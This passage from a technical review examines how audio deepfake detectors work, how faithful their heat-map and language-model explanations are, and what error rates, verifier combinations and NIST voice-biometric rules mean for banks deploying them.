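All four detectors detected synthetic events better than synthetic speech. The EER was between 8.3% and 13.4% when only the event was fake, and between 21.2% and 23.7% when only the speech was. Most of the errors on fake speech came from one generator, SoulX-Podcast, which imitates conversational podcast speech and was missing from the training data. The detectors had EERs of 36.7% to 49.5% on SoulX-Podcast, compared with 2.9% to 9.6% on the two sources they had trained on.

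Ge and colleagues attribute this to poor generalisation, and they cite earlier work in which detectors trained on read sentences did poorly on expressive speech. But with a single unseen source, they can't tell whether that source was only unfamiliar or also harder to detect. Retraining on some of its output would show which. Until someone does this, a bank could reasonably reject a training set made up only of read speech, since the bank's callers don't read aloud.

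The researchers then muted one of six frequency bands at a time in the test clips, without retraining the detectors. The table shows the EER when only the speech was fake:

| Detector | Nothing muted | 0–0.8 kHz muted | 7.2–8 kHz muted |
|---|---|---|---|
| XLS-R | 21.2% | 32.5% | 22.4% |
| Whisper | 23.2% | 26.7% | 28.4% |
| Qwen2-Audio, separate classifier | 23.7% | 25.8% | 21.4% |
| Qwen2-Audio, answers in a word | 23.3% | 25.6% | 21.3% |

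The detector with the XLS-R front end relied most on the lowest frequency band, which contains the fundamental frequency of the voice, while the one with the Whisper front end relied most on the highest. Both have the same kind of classifier and training recipe, so the difference must come from the front end. Ge and colleagues conclude that the front end, not the classifier, determines which parts of the signal a detector relies on.

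Their other results weaken this conclusion. Both Qwen2-Audio detectors also have a Whisper front end, but they did slightly better on fake speech without the top band. For fake events, muting 0.8–2.4 kHz raised the plain Whisper detector's EER from 8.3% to 25.3% but slightly lowered the EER of the Qwen2-Audio detectors. What follows the front end, or how developers adapt it, evidently matters too.

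For all four detectors, the 7.2–8 kHz band was the most important for catching fake events. A traditional telephone line carries sound only from about 0.3 to 3.4 kHz, so that evidence never reaches a call centre over such a line. An engineer can repeat the muting test on recordings from the bank's own lines in an afternoon, and choose a front end that relies on frequencies those lines carry.

This dataset labels any mixture with a synthetic component as fake, including a real voice in front of a synthetic sound. A bank using a detector trained on these labels could turn away a genuine customer calling from a shop that plays computer-generated music.

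### Detectors built on readable measurements

An engineer can avoid heat maps by building a detector from quantities people can already interpret. As noted earlier, Pascu and colleagues detected some ASVspoof 5 attacks by applying a threshold to one acoustic property. For one attack, the detector calls a clip fake if its unvoiced stretches last less than 0.12 seconds on average, so the rule itself explains each decision.

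The reason such a rule fails is also easy to see. On a YourTTS attack, it gave an EER of 97%, which means that the unvoiced stretches in these fakes were mostly longer than those in real speech, the opposite of the pattern the rule relies on. A similar failure inside XLS-R would appear only as a bad score.

Pascu and colleagues also trained a classifier on all 88 properties at once, in the same way as the wav2vec 2.0 classifier described earlier. These are averages over the 16 attacks:

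| Features | EER, same attack | EER, other 15 attacks |
|---|---|---|
| 88 readable properties | 2.4% | 36.6% |
| wav2vec 2.0 | 0.1% | 12.3% |

Greater readability therefore meant much worse performance on unfamiliar tools. The full set of 88 is also much harder to follow than a single rule, because a person has to consider all 88 weights at once.

The readable properties may be most useful for checking data. The variability of the slope at which loudness falls was among the two best properties for seven of the 16 attacks. If a single property almost separates the genuine clips from the fakes, as one did for YourTTS, a detector will probably learn it. The developer can then look for the source of the difference, and rebalance or reject the training set if it comes from how the files were prepared.

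### Written reasons from language models

Few fraud investigators can interpret a spectrogram, and a sentence such as "the pauses are too regular" would be easier for them to use. So several groups have asked language models that accept audio to explain their verdicts in words.

Chou, Zhu and Koppisetti (2026), in *ICLAD*, found that such models can't do this without help. Given a clip and a plain instruction, the models they tried almost always chose the same answer, whatever the clip. A model could also cite the same glitch in a recording as evidence that it was real and as evidence that it was fake. The researchers, two of whom work for the detection vendor Reality Defender, developed a procedure to filter out such reasons:

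1. Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash listens to labelled example clips without seeing the labels, and writes evidence for both answers.
2. It then sees the correct label and writes a corrected account that discounts misleading cues.
3. When a new clip arrives, a separate program checks whether it resembles the data that an ordinary detector, XLS-R with AASIST, knows well. If so, that detector decides and gives no written reason.
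4. Otherwise, Gemini receives the ten most similar examples with their accounts, and writes a verdict and reasons for the new clip.

| Test set | Accuracy, ordinary detector | Accuracy, combined system |
|---|---|---|
| ASVspoof 2021 deepfake | 86.8% | 82.5% |
| MLAAD | 80.0% | 59.3% |
| In-the-Wild | 69.1% | 77.8% |
| SpoofCeleb | 50.1% | 66.8% |
| Deepfake-Eval-2024 | 50.0% | 55.0% |

The combined system did better on the three sets of speech recorded outside studios and worse on the other two. Its improvement relied on 1,000 labelled examples, half of them from the same collection as the test clips, so an operator would need labelled fakes from its own calls to get similar gains. On Deepfake-Eval-2024, its results were still close to guessing.

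Chou and colleagues asked 22 people with experience in audio analysis to check the written reasons. With a simple instruction, 18.3% of 120 explanations described something that was not in the recording. The two-sided comparison reduced this to 10.0%, but giving the model a checklist of signs that people consider telling, such as breathing and intonation, raised it to about half. In one example, the system judged a genuine clip fake because it lacked lip smacks, tongue clicks and swallowing. A reviewer could use such a reason as a lead, but should not refuse a customer because of it.

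#### Training a model to give reasons

Developers can also train a language model to explain itself. Xie, Guo and colleagues (2026), in *Interpretable All-Type Audio Deepfake Detection with Audio LLMs via Frequency-Time Reinforcement Learning*, generated about 340,000 written rationales by giving one model each clip together with the correct answer and having a second model tidy the text. They trained a smaller model on these rationales and then improved it with rewards. For each response, the reward is

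$$r = r_{\text{acc}} + 0.1\,r_{\text{fmt}} + 0.1\,r_{\text{ft}}$$

where $r_{\text{acc}}$ is 1 for a correct verdict and $r_{\text{fmt}}$ is 1 for the required layout. The last term, $r_{\text{ft}}$, is 1 if the response has at least one complete sentence about frequency and one about timing, and 0.5 if it has only one of the two.

A response with the right verdict and both sentences earns a reward of 1.2, whether the sentences are true or invented. The model reached 99.75% accuracy on the 2019 ASVspoof evaluation set, slightly above the 99.58% of XLS-R with AASIST, but accuracy doesn't measure whether its reasons are true. The writer of the training rationales also already knew the answer they were justifying. To use this method, an engineer would need a reward that checks the claims, for example by removing the frequency band the model mentions and measuring whether the verdict changes.

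#### Basing the text on heat maps

In *XAI-Grounded Explanation Generation for Speech Deepfake Detection*, Li, Sun and colleagues (2026) generated written explanations using evidence from actual detectors. They produced heat maps with three attribution methods, and a model that reads images summarised the suspicious times and frequencies. An audio language model then wrote the explanation from this summary and the recording. They used PartialSpoof, a dataset of clips in which only some stretches are fake. The dataset records where those stretches are, so they could check whether the explanations pointed to the right place.

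Two measures compare the interval an explanation marks as suspicious with the stretch that is actually fake. The first is the share of explanations whose interval lies entirely inside a fake stretch. The second is overlap, the time the two intervals share divided by the time they cover together. If the fake stretch runs from 1 to 2 seconds, a guess of 0 to 3 seconds has an overlap of a third but does not lie inside it. A guess of 1.4 to 1.5 seconds lies inside it but has an overlap of only a tenth.

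| Evidence given to the language model | Interval inside the fake stretch | Overlap |
|---|---|---|
| Recording only | 4.9% | 0.27 |
| Recording and LIME maps | 81.1% | 0.16 |
| Recording and all evidence from one detector | 49.2% | 0.24 |
| Recording and all evidence from three detectors | 29.5% | 0.13 |

Given only the recording, the model mostly produced intervals that were too long. Adding the maps made the intervals narrower and far more often correct, but did not increase the overlap. A reviewer could use the result to decide which second of a suspicious call to replay first. Adding evidence from more detectors made the intervals less accurate, which Li and colleagues attribute to the difficulty of reasoning over so much material.

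Twenty people also rated how well the explanations were grounded in audible evidence. The average rating rose from 1.75 out of 5 with the recording alone to 3.75 with all the evidence from one detector. The raters knew beforehand that every clip was fake, so the ratings do not measure whether the explanations would help them detect a fake.

So far, this method offers little to a genuine customer whom the detector has refused. Li and colleagues kept only fake clips that all their models had classified correctly, so they did not study explanations of mistakes. They also tried some genuine clips and found them harder to explain, because the text has to explain why nothing is wrong.

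## Whether the explanations can be believed

*A Framework for Evaluating Faithfulness in Explainable AI* (Buck, Cosma and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes plausibility from faithfulness. An explanation is plausible if it looks sensible to a person, and faithful if it identifies what drives the model's decision. A heat map that highlights a buzz in a caller's voice is plausible because people expect synthetic speech to buzz, but the detector may have based its score on the silence before the first word. If so, an engineer who trusted the map might remove buzzing clips from the training data while the detector went on using silence.

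### Removing what a map marks

Researchers usually test whether an attribution map is faithful by altering the recording and measuring how the score changes. *Listening with Attention* (2026) describes two such tests for speech recognition. A deletion test removes the parts with the highest attribution first, and an insertion test starts from a masked recording and restores the parts in the same order. If the map is faithful, performance should collapse early in the deletion test and recover quickly in the insertion test.

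Suppose a detector gives a four-second clip a fake score of 0.9. One explanation map marks the clip's third second as the most important, and another marks the first. If removing the third second lowers the score to 0.3 and removing the first lowers it only to 0.85, the map that marked the third second is more faithful.

Buck and colleagues ran a similar test on recordings of 14 types of machine, using a model that detects abnormal sounds. They removed one frequency band at a time, measured how much the model's score changed, and compared the changes with the importance that four attribution methods had given each band. A correlation of 1 would mean a perfect ranking of the bands. Occlusion reached 0.88, Grad-CAM 0.54, Integrated Gradients 0.53 and SmoothGrad 0.40. Grad-CAM's correlation ranged from 0.92 for a toy car to −0.25 for a toy train.

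Occlusion masks patches of the input and records the change in the output, which is nearly the same procedure as the test. Buck and colleagues acknowledge that this similarity gives occlusion an advantage.

### When removal creates unfamiliar sound

A detector may react to the edit instead of to the missing part. If an engineer replaces part of a fake with digital silence, a detector that treats silence as a sign of genuine speech may lower its fake score whichever part is missing. The drop would then be wrongly taken as evidence that the map is right. Li and colleagues add that masking disrupts the alignment of the waves that make up a sound and introduces digital artefacts of the kind a spoofing detector looks for.

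They therefore raised the marked region's amplitude by only 1% and divided the change in the detector's output by the region's area. Regions that a language model chose with the help of LIME maps were 327 times as sensitive as those it chose from the recording alone. With Integrated Gradients, they were 9 times as sensitive. But dividing by area favours narrow regions, and the LIME explanations were narrow. A response to a 1% change also doesn't show that the detector's verdict depends on the region.

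Another remedy is to retrain the model on audio with the same part removed, as Buck and colleagues describe doing for each frequency band. The edited sound then matches the training data. But the retrained model may use other evidence, so the test measures which parts a new model can do without and doesn't establish which parts the original model used.

### A relevancy method for transformer detectors

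*What Does an Audio Deepfake Detector Focus on?* (Grinberg, Kumar and colleagues, 2025) compares four attribution methods on Tak and colleagues' published wav2vec 2.0 and AASIST detector, which has an EER of 0.2% on the 2019 ASVspoof evaluation set and 10.8% on In-the-Wild. Three of the methods are Grad-CAM, DeepSHAP and GradientSHAP, the version of SHAP that Ge and colleagues had used to study individual attacks. The fourth is the researchers' own, Gradient Average Transformer Relevancy (GATR). All four researchers work for the detection vendor Reality Defender.

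The wav2vec 2.0 front end is a transformer, a network whose layers apply attention weights between the moments of a recording. GATR follows these weights from layer to layer:

1. For each layer $i$, multiply every attention weight in the table $A_i$ by its gradient, which is how fast the output score changes with that weight. Keep the positive products and average them over the layer's parallel attention heads. Call the result $\bar{A}_i$.
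2. Start with a table $R$ in which each moment depends only on itself, and update it at every layer:

$$R \leftarrow R + \bar{A}_i R$$

3. Subtract the starting table, whose entries would otherwise dominate. Row $t$ now contains the contribution of each input moment to output moment $t$.
4. Average the rows, with a larger weight $W_t$ for the output moments that affect the score most, and stretch the result to the length of the recording:

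$$r = \frac{\sum_t W_t R_t}{\sum_t W_t}$$

A toy network with one layer and two moments might have a final table in which row 1 is (0.1, 0.4) and row 2 is (0, 0.2). If the first output moment has weight 3 and the second has weight 1, the first input moment gets (3 × 0.1 + 1 × 0)/4 = 0.075, and the second gets (3 × 0.4 + 1 × 0.2)/4 = 0.35. The heat map would mark the second input moment as nearly five times as important as the first.

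GATR adapts an image method that takes its result from a single row, the one for a special summary token. Detectors of this design have no such token, so GATR averages the rows instead.

### Four methods, different maps

For one genuine clip, DeepSHAP marked mainly the stretches without speech, while GradientSHAP marked the speech. The four methods also disagreed when Grinberg and colleagues averaged the results over the whole 2019 evaluation set. One likely reason is that DeepSHAP used 20 genuine recordings as its baseline, while GradientSHAP used zero, which favours loud speech.

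To choose between the methods, Grinberg and colleagues ran two sorts of test. In one, they multiplied the waveform by the heat map, so that parts with low importance faded, and checked whether the detector kept its verdict and its confidence. In the other, they replaced between 10% and 90% of the recording with noise, starting with either the most or the least important moments, and summarised the EER as the area under its curve. They used noise of the same variance as the recording, not silence, because the detector had trained on noisy speech. Each cell gives the result for the 2019 data and then for In-the-Wild:

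| Method | Verdict kept | Average drop in confidence | Errors, most important parts replaced (higher is better) | Errors, least important parts replaced (lower is better) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Grad-CAM | 94.5% / 73.6% | 5.7 / 30.0 | 9.9 / 32.8 | 7.1 / 26.5 |
| GradientSHAP | 95.9% / 66.9% | 9.4 / 26.2 | 24.2 / 42.4 | 6.7 / 18.2 |
| DeepSHAP | 88.2% / 54.1% | 10.6 / 26.4 | 15.4 / 39.8 | 10.6 / 23.3 |
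| GATR | 99.8% / 93.8% | 0.4 / 22.0 | 14.6 / 25.8 | 2.2 / 12.7 |

GATR did best on four of the study's six measures on both datasets, and Grinberg and colleagues chose it by majority vote. However, a map that gave every moment full importance would score perfectly on the verdict and confidence measures without explaining anything, because it would leave the recording unchanged. GATR's lead on those two measures could partly be because its maps are broad.

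The noise tests depend only on how a method ranks the moments, so they avoid this problem. GATR was best at finding moments that don't matter, but on In-the-Wild, adding noise to the moments it ranked most important did less damage than with any other method. GradientSHAP had the widest gap between the two noise tests on both datasets, so someone who gave those tests more weight could have chosen it from the same numbers.

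### Clips whose faked stretch is known

Grinberg and colleagues rejected GradientSHAP mainly because of a test on PartialSpoof, the dataset of partly faked clips that Li and colleagues also used. In that test, Grinberg's team checked whether a map gives the faked part more importance when the detector calls the clip fake. The detector's EER on this dataset was 6.6%.

| Method | Share of total importance in the faked stretches | Share of the highest-ranked moments in the faked stretches |
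|---|---|---|
| Grad-CAM | 0.42 | 0.43 |
| GradientSHAP | 0.40 | 0.40 |
| DeepSHAP | 0.45 | 0.44 |
| GATR | 0.44 | 0.51 |

The researchers conclude that every method except GradientSHAP gave the faked stretches high importance. They base this on scores that measure, as a percentage, how much the average importance of each kind of region differs from the average for all audio. They then rescaled the scores so that the largest in magnitude was 1 or −1, which preserves the direction of the difference but hides its size.

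Above-average importance in one region has to balance below-average importance in the other, and the published scores of about 0.70 and 1.00 balance only if 41% of the audio was faked. An uninformative map, which spreads importance evenly, would therefore score about 0.41 in both columns. GATR's 0.51 is a modest improvement on that, and most of the other figures are close to 0.41.

Even a faithful map could do poorly on this test. A detector might identify a partly faked clip by the join between real and synthetic speech, or by a contrast with the genuine part, and a faithful map would mark those places. The test measures whether a map shows a reviewer where the fake speech is, which is useful but different from faithfulness.

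### Patterns that change with the dataset

Earlier claims about what detectors use, such as the vowel traces that Ge and colleagues described, came from small samples of clips. Grinberg and colleagues checked such claims by averaging GATR's importance scores over whole datasets:

| | ASVspoof 2019 | In-the-Wild |
|---|---|---|
| Genuine clips, most important | Non-speech | Non-speech |
| Fake clips, most important | Quiet speech, as at the onset of the voice | Loud speech |
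| Fake clips, least important | Non-speech | Quiet speech |
| Vowels and consonants in fake clips | Unstressed vowels first, then consonants | All vowels about equal, consonants lowest |

The same detector seemed to use nearly opposite parts of the fakes in the two datasets. An engineer who had studied only the 2019 clips might have built a safeguard around the onset of the voice, which mattered least in the newer fakes. Grinberg and colleagues conclude that examining single clips helps researchers form hypotheses, which they must then test on whole datasets.

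These averages come from GATR alone, so any errors it makes affect them. The result for genuine clips has independent support, since Rubio and colleagues changed a similar detector's decisions by adding silence. Grinberg and colleagues warn that a detector that behaves this way is easy to mislead by altering the background noise or running a denoiser. Many phones suppress background noise automatically, so a genuine customer's phone could remove the evidence that they are genuine.

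### Copies of one model

An explanation method that gives a different answer each time is of little use, even if it is right on average. Shen, Mohebbi and colleagues (2025), in *On the reliability of feature attribution methods for speech classification*, trained nine copies of a wav2vec 2.0 model from different random starting points to recognise a speaker's gender, identity or spoken command. The copies were right at least 99% of the time and agreed on nearly every clip.

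The researchers compared the 20% of moments that a method ranked highest in each copy. Random rankings would share about 20% of these moments. LIME's rankings shared barely more than that in most cases, and those from Integrated Gradients, the most consistent method, shared less than half on most tasks. Averaging the scores over words or short frames did not help. Agreement was acceptable only when the researchers removed whole words and the task depended on particular words, as with spoken commands.

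Spoofing detection probably resembles speaker identification more than command recognition, because the evidence can be spread over the whole utterance. Shen and colleagues did not test spoofing detection, and they assume that copies with the same verdicts use the same evidence. If the copies had learned different cues, their maps could differ and all be faithful. Müller and colleagues did find that near-identical detectors diverge on outside speech. Either way, for a bank, last year's heat maps may no longer apply after the vendor retrains the detector.

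A consistent explanation isn't necessarily faithful either. *When and why do handcrafted cues help self-supervised anti-spoofing?* (2026) tested attention maps, which many studies present as explanations, by intervening on what a spoofing detector attends to. Attention correlated fairly well with the effect of the interventions on replayed speech (0.62), but on synthesised and converted speech the correlation was −0.28, too weak to distinguish from chance. The maps were stable in both cases. Attention is an unreliable guide because later layers determine how much the attended features contribute to the decision.

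### Changing the map without changing the verdict

The errors described so far are accidental, but someone can also cause them on purpose. Kitłowski, Wiącek and Modrzejewski (2026), in *The Perceived Fragility of Explanations in Audio Models*, altered 100 recordings so that the heat maps changed while the verdict stayed the same. They tested the attribution methods Grad-CAM and layer-wise relevance propagation on three detectors: VGGish (a convolutional network), the Audio Spectrogram Transformer (AST) and SpecTTTra (designed for synthetic music).

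Kitłowski and colleagues limited the changes to a fixed amplitude and penalised any that altered the verdict or rose above the masking threshold, the level below which other sounds in the recording hide a change. By automatic quality measures, the altered recordings were close to the originals. On ViSQOL, which runs from 1 to 5, the median score was between 4.15 and 4.89 depending on the detector. The researchers did not ask people to listen, so "inaudible" here rests on these measures and on the model of hearing.

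They measured the effect with a score that combines how far the map moved with the sound quality, and that falls to zero if the verdict changes. They published the scores as ranks, where a lower number means a more vulnerable detector. AST had an average rank of 3.0, VGGish 4.2 and SpecTTTra 7.8. The ranks show which detector's maps were easiest to manipulate, but not how far the maps moved.

The recordings were songs, not speech. Dense rock and electronic tracks were the easiest to manipulate, and sparse recordings with frequent silences were the hardest because they offer fewer places to hide a change. Speech has many pauses, so it may be harder to manipulate than most music, but nobody seems to have tested this on phone calls. The methods also used the detector's gradients, which requires access to its parameters. The study did not test whether an attacker with only a stand-in detector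 could do the same.

A false explanation map doesn't help a fraudster whose cloned voice already passes the detector. It is more dangerous when the detector flags a call and a person reviews it, because a map that pointed to traffic noise instead of the voice might lead the reviewer to overrule a correct alarm.

### Explanations where the detector fails

A bank most needs an explanation when the detector misjudges speech from a new cloning tool. Biswas (2026), in *The Calibrated Deepfake Trust Score (CDTS)*, found that explanations are least faithful in that situation, but the study used images of faces, not speech.

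He measured a detector's competence on each face generator by its AUC, which ranged from 0.43 to 0.95 for his main detector, a convolutional network named Xception. To measure faithfulness, he divided each image into 64 squares and recorded the Grad-CAM importance of each. He then removed one square at a time, noted the change in the fake score, and computed the rank correlation between importance and change. Across 20 generators, faithfulness correlated strongly with competence (r = 0.94). On the face-swapping tool SimSwap, which the detector handled well, removing the squares that Grad-CAM marked as important did change the score. On PixArt, where the detector did worse than guessing, a square's importance was unrelated to the change in score when it was removed.

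Biswas did not use an ordinary deletion curve because a competent detector gives fakes a fake score close to 1, and removing one important region may barely lower that score even though the detector used the region. His first analysis, which used deletion curves, ranked the generators in the opposite order. Engineers testing a spoofing detector would face the same problem with the fakes it detects most confidently.

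The correlation is only limited evidence of a cause, because the generators differ in more than how well the detector handles them. Biswas lowered the detector's competence while keeping the images fixed, but did not measure faithfulness in that experiment. The detector's fake scores were also low on the generators it missed. Removing a square may have changed those scores only slightly, in which case the ranking of the squares would be mostly noise.

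#### Would the result hold for speech?

The figures from Grinberg and colleagues allow a rough check, because their detector was much less accurate on In-the-Wild than on the 2019 data. For every attribution method, the detector changed its decision more often and its confidence fell further on In-the-Wild, as Biswas's result would predict. But any edit can more easily change the decision of a less confident detector, so these differences don't prove that the maps were worse. The gap between the two noise columns did not shrink for any method, which suggests that the maps' ranking of moments was still somewhat useful.

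The detector also still separated most real and fake clips in the In-the-Wild dataset, whereas Biswas found the worst explanations on generators where the detector performed near or below chance. A proper test would repeat his measurements on speech from many cloning tools, including several whose clones the detector misses. If the result held, an investigator who asked why a clone got through would receive a map with no useful information and couldn't tell that by looking at it.

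Biswas suggests using the average uncertainty of a batch's scores to monitor a detector's competence without labels. Greater uncertainty went with lower competence on all three of his detectors, though the correlation ranged from −0.95 to only −0.38. Each of his batches came from one generator, but a bank could not group its calls this way because it receives clones from different tools mixed in with far more genuine calls.

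### What people do with a reason

Unaided listeners need help recognising genuine speech as well as fakes. In *Eroding Trust in Real Speech*, participants recognised 64.1% of genuine clips, down from 72.7% in 2021. A reviewer who already doubts real voices might treat any highlighted patch as confirmation that a clip is fake.

No published experiment seems to have tested whether heat maps help people judge suspect speech. The nearest one, *PITCH* (Mittal, Jakobsson and colleagues, 2024), used short written reasons. It studied calls in which an agent asks the caller to do something that live voice cloning handles badly, such as whispering or cupping a hand over the mouth. A program scores the response by whether the caller did the task, how many words were lost and how natural the speech sounds.

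The 91 participants judged each clip and stated their confidence. They then saw the program's verdict, sometimes with a reason, and could change their answer. The researchers had told them the program was right 87.7% of the time. Over 8,372 responses, their accuracy rose from 72.6% to 79.4%.

In the 726 cases where participants were right and the program was wrong, they also gave up the correct answer 216 times (29.8%). They changed their answer in 781 of the 1,720 cases (45.4%) where they were wrong and the program was right. Agreement with the program raised their confidence by about 8 points when both were right and about 9 when both were wrong.

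Adding a reason made no significant difference to how often participants corrected their mistakes (42.4% with a reason, 43.0% without). That was true even though the reasons were probably more faithful than most heat maps, since they came from the three criteria that made up the program's score. The comparison did not measure whether reasons protected people from the program's mistakes.

Half the clips in this test were fake, a far larger share than in a bank's calls. The program alone was also more accurate (87.7%) than the people it advised. When the researchers used the answer of whichever was more confident, the program or the person, accuracy was 84.5%.

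Studies of images and video are weaker evidence about voices, but they raise similar concerns. *Human Perception of Audio Deepfakes* (2021) describes a video experiment where an AI system's predictions improved people's accuracy overall but lowered it when the predictions were wrong. Groh and colleagues published a video experiment in 2022 with the same two-step design as *PITCH*. *Explaining and Improving Information Complementarities in Multi-Agent Decision-making* (2025) reports that that experiment's AI adviser was about 65% accurate. A reanalysis, *Unexploited Information Value in Human-AI Collaboration* (2024), concludes that showing predictions alone may not improve decisions and recommends trying explanations.

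In *LayLens* (2025), 15 people read explanations of 10 manipulated images, and 80% said they felt more confident about detecting deepfakes in future. The survey included no genuine images, so it could not measure whether they had become better at it. A bank would be at risk if explanations made its reviewers more confident but no more skilled.

*Fooling the Mind Twice* (2026), a study of audiovisual deepfakes, calls for controlled experiments that measure reliance, bias and confidence as well as accuracy, on material that participants have not seen before. For voice calls, researchers could show one group of reviewers only the detector's verdict, a second group the verdict with its heat map, and a third group the verdict with a heat map from a different call. If the wrong maps persuaded reviewers as often as the right ones, the maps would be making reviewers more confident without informing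 them.

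## Deciding whether and how to deploy

Few of the calls a bank receives are fraudulent, and this affects a spoofing detector's usefulness as much as its error rate does. An operator can estimate the effect before buying a detector. Hong and colleagues reported that one detector had an equal error rate (EER) of 0.83% on cloning tools included in its training and 24.84% on tools that were not.

### A million calls

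Suppose a bank receives a million calls, 100 of them fraud attempts with a cloned voice, and runs this detector at the equal-error threshold.

| | EER 0.83% | EER 24.84% |
|---|---|---|
| Genuine callers flagged | about 8,300 | about 248,000 |
| Fakes missed | about 1 | about 25 |
| Alarms for each fake caught | about 85 | about 3,300 |

If each alarm took $5 of staff time, each fake caught would cost the bank about $420 at the lower error rate and about $16,500 at the higher one. If a typical fraud costs thousands, the first cost is easy to justify but the second is not, even though the detector still catches three-quarters of the fakes at the higher error rate.

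#### Why neither result may appear in service

Both columns assume a threshold at which the two error rates are equal. A bank has to set its threshold in advance, so its errors depend on which scores have shifted since then.

In the bell-curve model from the section on theoretical limits, the higher EER corresponds to a smaller gap between the average scores of genuine and fake speech. The gap can shrink because new fakes score more like genuine speech, or because genuine callers score more like fakes. If the bank keeps its laboratory threshold, the two cases give opposite results:

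| What changed | Genuine callers flagged | Fakes missed |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 8,300 | 1 |
| New fakes score higher | 8,300 | 85 |
| Genuine callers score lower | 850,000 | 1 |

The last two rows have the same EER, 24.84%. In one case, most of the fraud would get past the detector without the bank noticing. In the other, the bank would have to switch the detector off within hours. A real change would probably mix the two, since both new cloning tools and unfamiliar recording conditions raised errors in the out-of-domain tests.

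### Adding the verifier

A clone that passes the detector can still fail the voice match. The verifier that Hong and colleagues trained accepted 82.7% of the clones from Bert-VITS2, the most successful of their three tools. If the verifier and the detector make independent errors, the number of successful frauds per 100 attempts is

$$100 \times 0.827 \times 0.2484 \approx 20$$

at the higher error rate and less than one at the lower. With no detector, it would be 83.

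If the detector's and verifier's decisions aren't independent, anywhere from 8 to 25 of the 100 clones could get through. The detector misses 25 and the verifier rejects 17. Eight get through if all 17 are among the 25, and all 25 get through if none are.

Even this range is only an illustration, because the 82.7% and the 24.84% come from different test sets, and nobody ran the second set of fakes through the verifier.

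A fraudster's overall chance of success also grows with each attempt. The US standards institute NIST lets a biometric system allow five failed attempts in a row before imposing a delay. A fraudster with a one-in-five chance per call and five independent tries would succeed about two-thirds of the time.

Genuine customers have to pass both checks, so the two together refuse more of them than either would alone. iProov, a face verification vendor, raised this trade-off in comments to NIST, citing the computer scientist John Daugman. NIST recommends that a biometric system reject fewer than 5% of genuine attempts. A verifier that rejected exactly 5% would refuse about 50,000 of the million callers. Adding the detector would raise that to about 58,000 at the lower error rate and 286,000 at the higher one. At the lower rate, most refusals would come from the verifier, so a bank that counted only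 the detector's false alarms would underestimate how many customers it turned away.

### NIST's ban on voice comparison

In July 2025 NIST finished revising its rules on how people prove who they are to government systems. The authentication volume, *Digital Identity Guidelines* (2025), contains the sentence "Biometric comparison based on voice SHALL NOT be used." SHALL NOT marks a binding requirement, whereas SHOULD marks a recommendation. The sentence was still in the web edition, *Authenticator and Verifier Requirements*, in August 2026.

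The rule comes from NIST standards that, according to the base volume (NIST, 2025), set minimum requirements for federal information systems and exclude national security systems. They do not bind a private bank, a state agency or anyone outside the United States. An agency with a telephone helpline would also need to establish whether the guidelines cover the helpline. But Alms, in *NIST releases final digital identity guidelines after years of drafts*, notes that many non-governmental organisations also look to the guidelines, and they affect suppliers who want certification. Biometric Update's *Kantara updates digital identity certification criteria for latest NIST revision* reports that the Kantara Initiative, which certifies identity services, has published criteria for the new authentication volume.

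#### NIST's reasons

NIST gives no reason specific to voice. It gives five for limiting biometrics in general:

- The false match rate does not account for active impersonation.
- A biometric comparison is a matter of probability, whereas checking a password or a key is not.
- Few systems offer a way to revoke a biometric once somebody has stolen it.
- Biometric characteristics are not secrets, and others can often obtain them online.
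- Storing them centrally creates privacy risks.

A voice verifier can meet NIST's false match requirement and still be easily fooled. NIST requires a rate of one in 10,000 or better against people who make no effort to imitate the customer, and Hong and colleagues had set the verifier they fooled to exactly that rate.

These reasons also apply to faces, yet NIST permits face recognition if the system includes attack detection. NIST does not explain why it treats voices differently. The reason may be that attack detection is less dependable for voices, but this is a guess.

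A call centre would struggle to comply even without the ban. NIST allows biometrics only together with a registered physical authenticator, such as a phone or security key. When a central server does the comparison, the system must first authenticate the device that captures the sample and then use a protected channel. An ordinary telephone line provides neither device authentication nor a protected channel.

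#### Objections to the guidelines

NIST added the ban late. Its August 2024 draft for public comment, *Digital Identity Guidelines* (2024), does not contain the ban, so nobody commenting on that draft could object to it. The objections on file concern the wider limits on biometrics, or earlier versions.

Pomcor's *Comments on the Recommended Use of Biometrics in the New Digital Identity* (2017), written about the previous revision of NIST's guidelines, comes closest to defending voice verification. It argued that a proposed requirement for revocable biometrics would keep agencies from using up-to-date face and voice verification with attack detection, which private companies already used. That argument now carries less weight for voice because voice cloning has improved so much since then. BIO-key, a biometrics vendor, objected to the first draft of the new revision, calling NIST's reasons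 for requiring a physical device "flimsy" and complaining about the cost of equipping every user.

Other critics thought NIST's tests were too weak. The 2024 draft recommended that systems accept fewer than 15% of impostor attacks in testing. FaceTec (2024), a face recognition vendor, called that limit "effectively meaningless" because an attacker who finds a method that works will keep using it, and the acceptance rate in service will rise. FaceTec asked for a limit of zero. NIST lowered the limit to 7%.

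FaceTec has a good point about attackers, but no test can demonstrate a rate of zero. If a system rejects all 42 of 42 independent clones, the test shows at most, with 95% confidence, that the true acceptance rate is below 7%. NIST's limit doesn't apply to voice, which NIST bans, but a bank can use it as a benchmark. The combined acceptance rate of 20% calculated above is far over that limit. To meet it against Bert-VITS2, a detector with independent errors could miss at most about 8.5% of the clones.

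Bringer (2024), in *Brief comments on 63B-4*, argued that standard test suites miss the weaknesses of current systems, and asked for evaluators who actively look for vulnerabilities. The final text of 63B-4 cites such security evaluation methods, but only as a recommendation.

### Voice as one factor among several

Most of those who would not ban voice checks agree that a bank should not rely on voice alone. The think tank ITIF asked US financial regulators to forbid this in *Ban Financial Institutions From Relying Solely on Voice Authentication* (2024). Hong and colleagues, two of whom work for the Chinese bank WeBank, conclude that voice verification alone is unlikely to protect accounts reliably and recommend combining it with other factors.

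Berisha and colleagues would limit the detector further, using it to flag suspicious calls, trigger a second check or contribute a risk score alongside other evidence. They would not make it the main control for financial transactions or authentication. They suggest using some evidence that a better voice clone cannot supply, such as confirmation through another channel and proof from the recording device that it captured live sound.

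Privacy and consumer groups are more sceptical of the biometric itself. EPIC, a US privacy organisation, told NIST that generative AI is making face and voice biometrics easier to fool, and preferred checks on the user's own device, in person or with live help. The National Consumer Law Center's *Deepfake based financial fraud letter to CFPB and FTC* (2023) suggested that the two federal agencies scrutinise whether biometric authentication is viable at all. That year, according to Biometric Update's *US pols worried about voice cloning. Industry says they've got it covered*, Senator Sherrod Brown asked six large banks how they secured voice recognition. He then joined three other senators in asking the consumer finance regulator for guardrails, though they requested no specific action.

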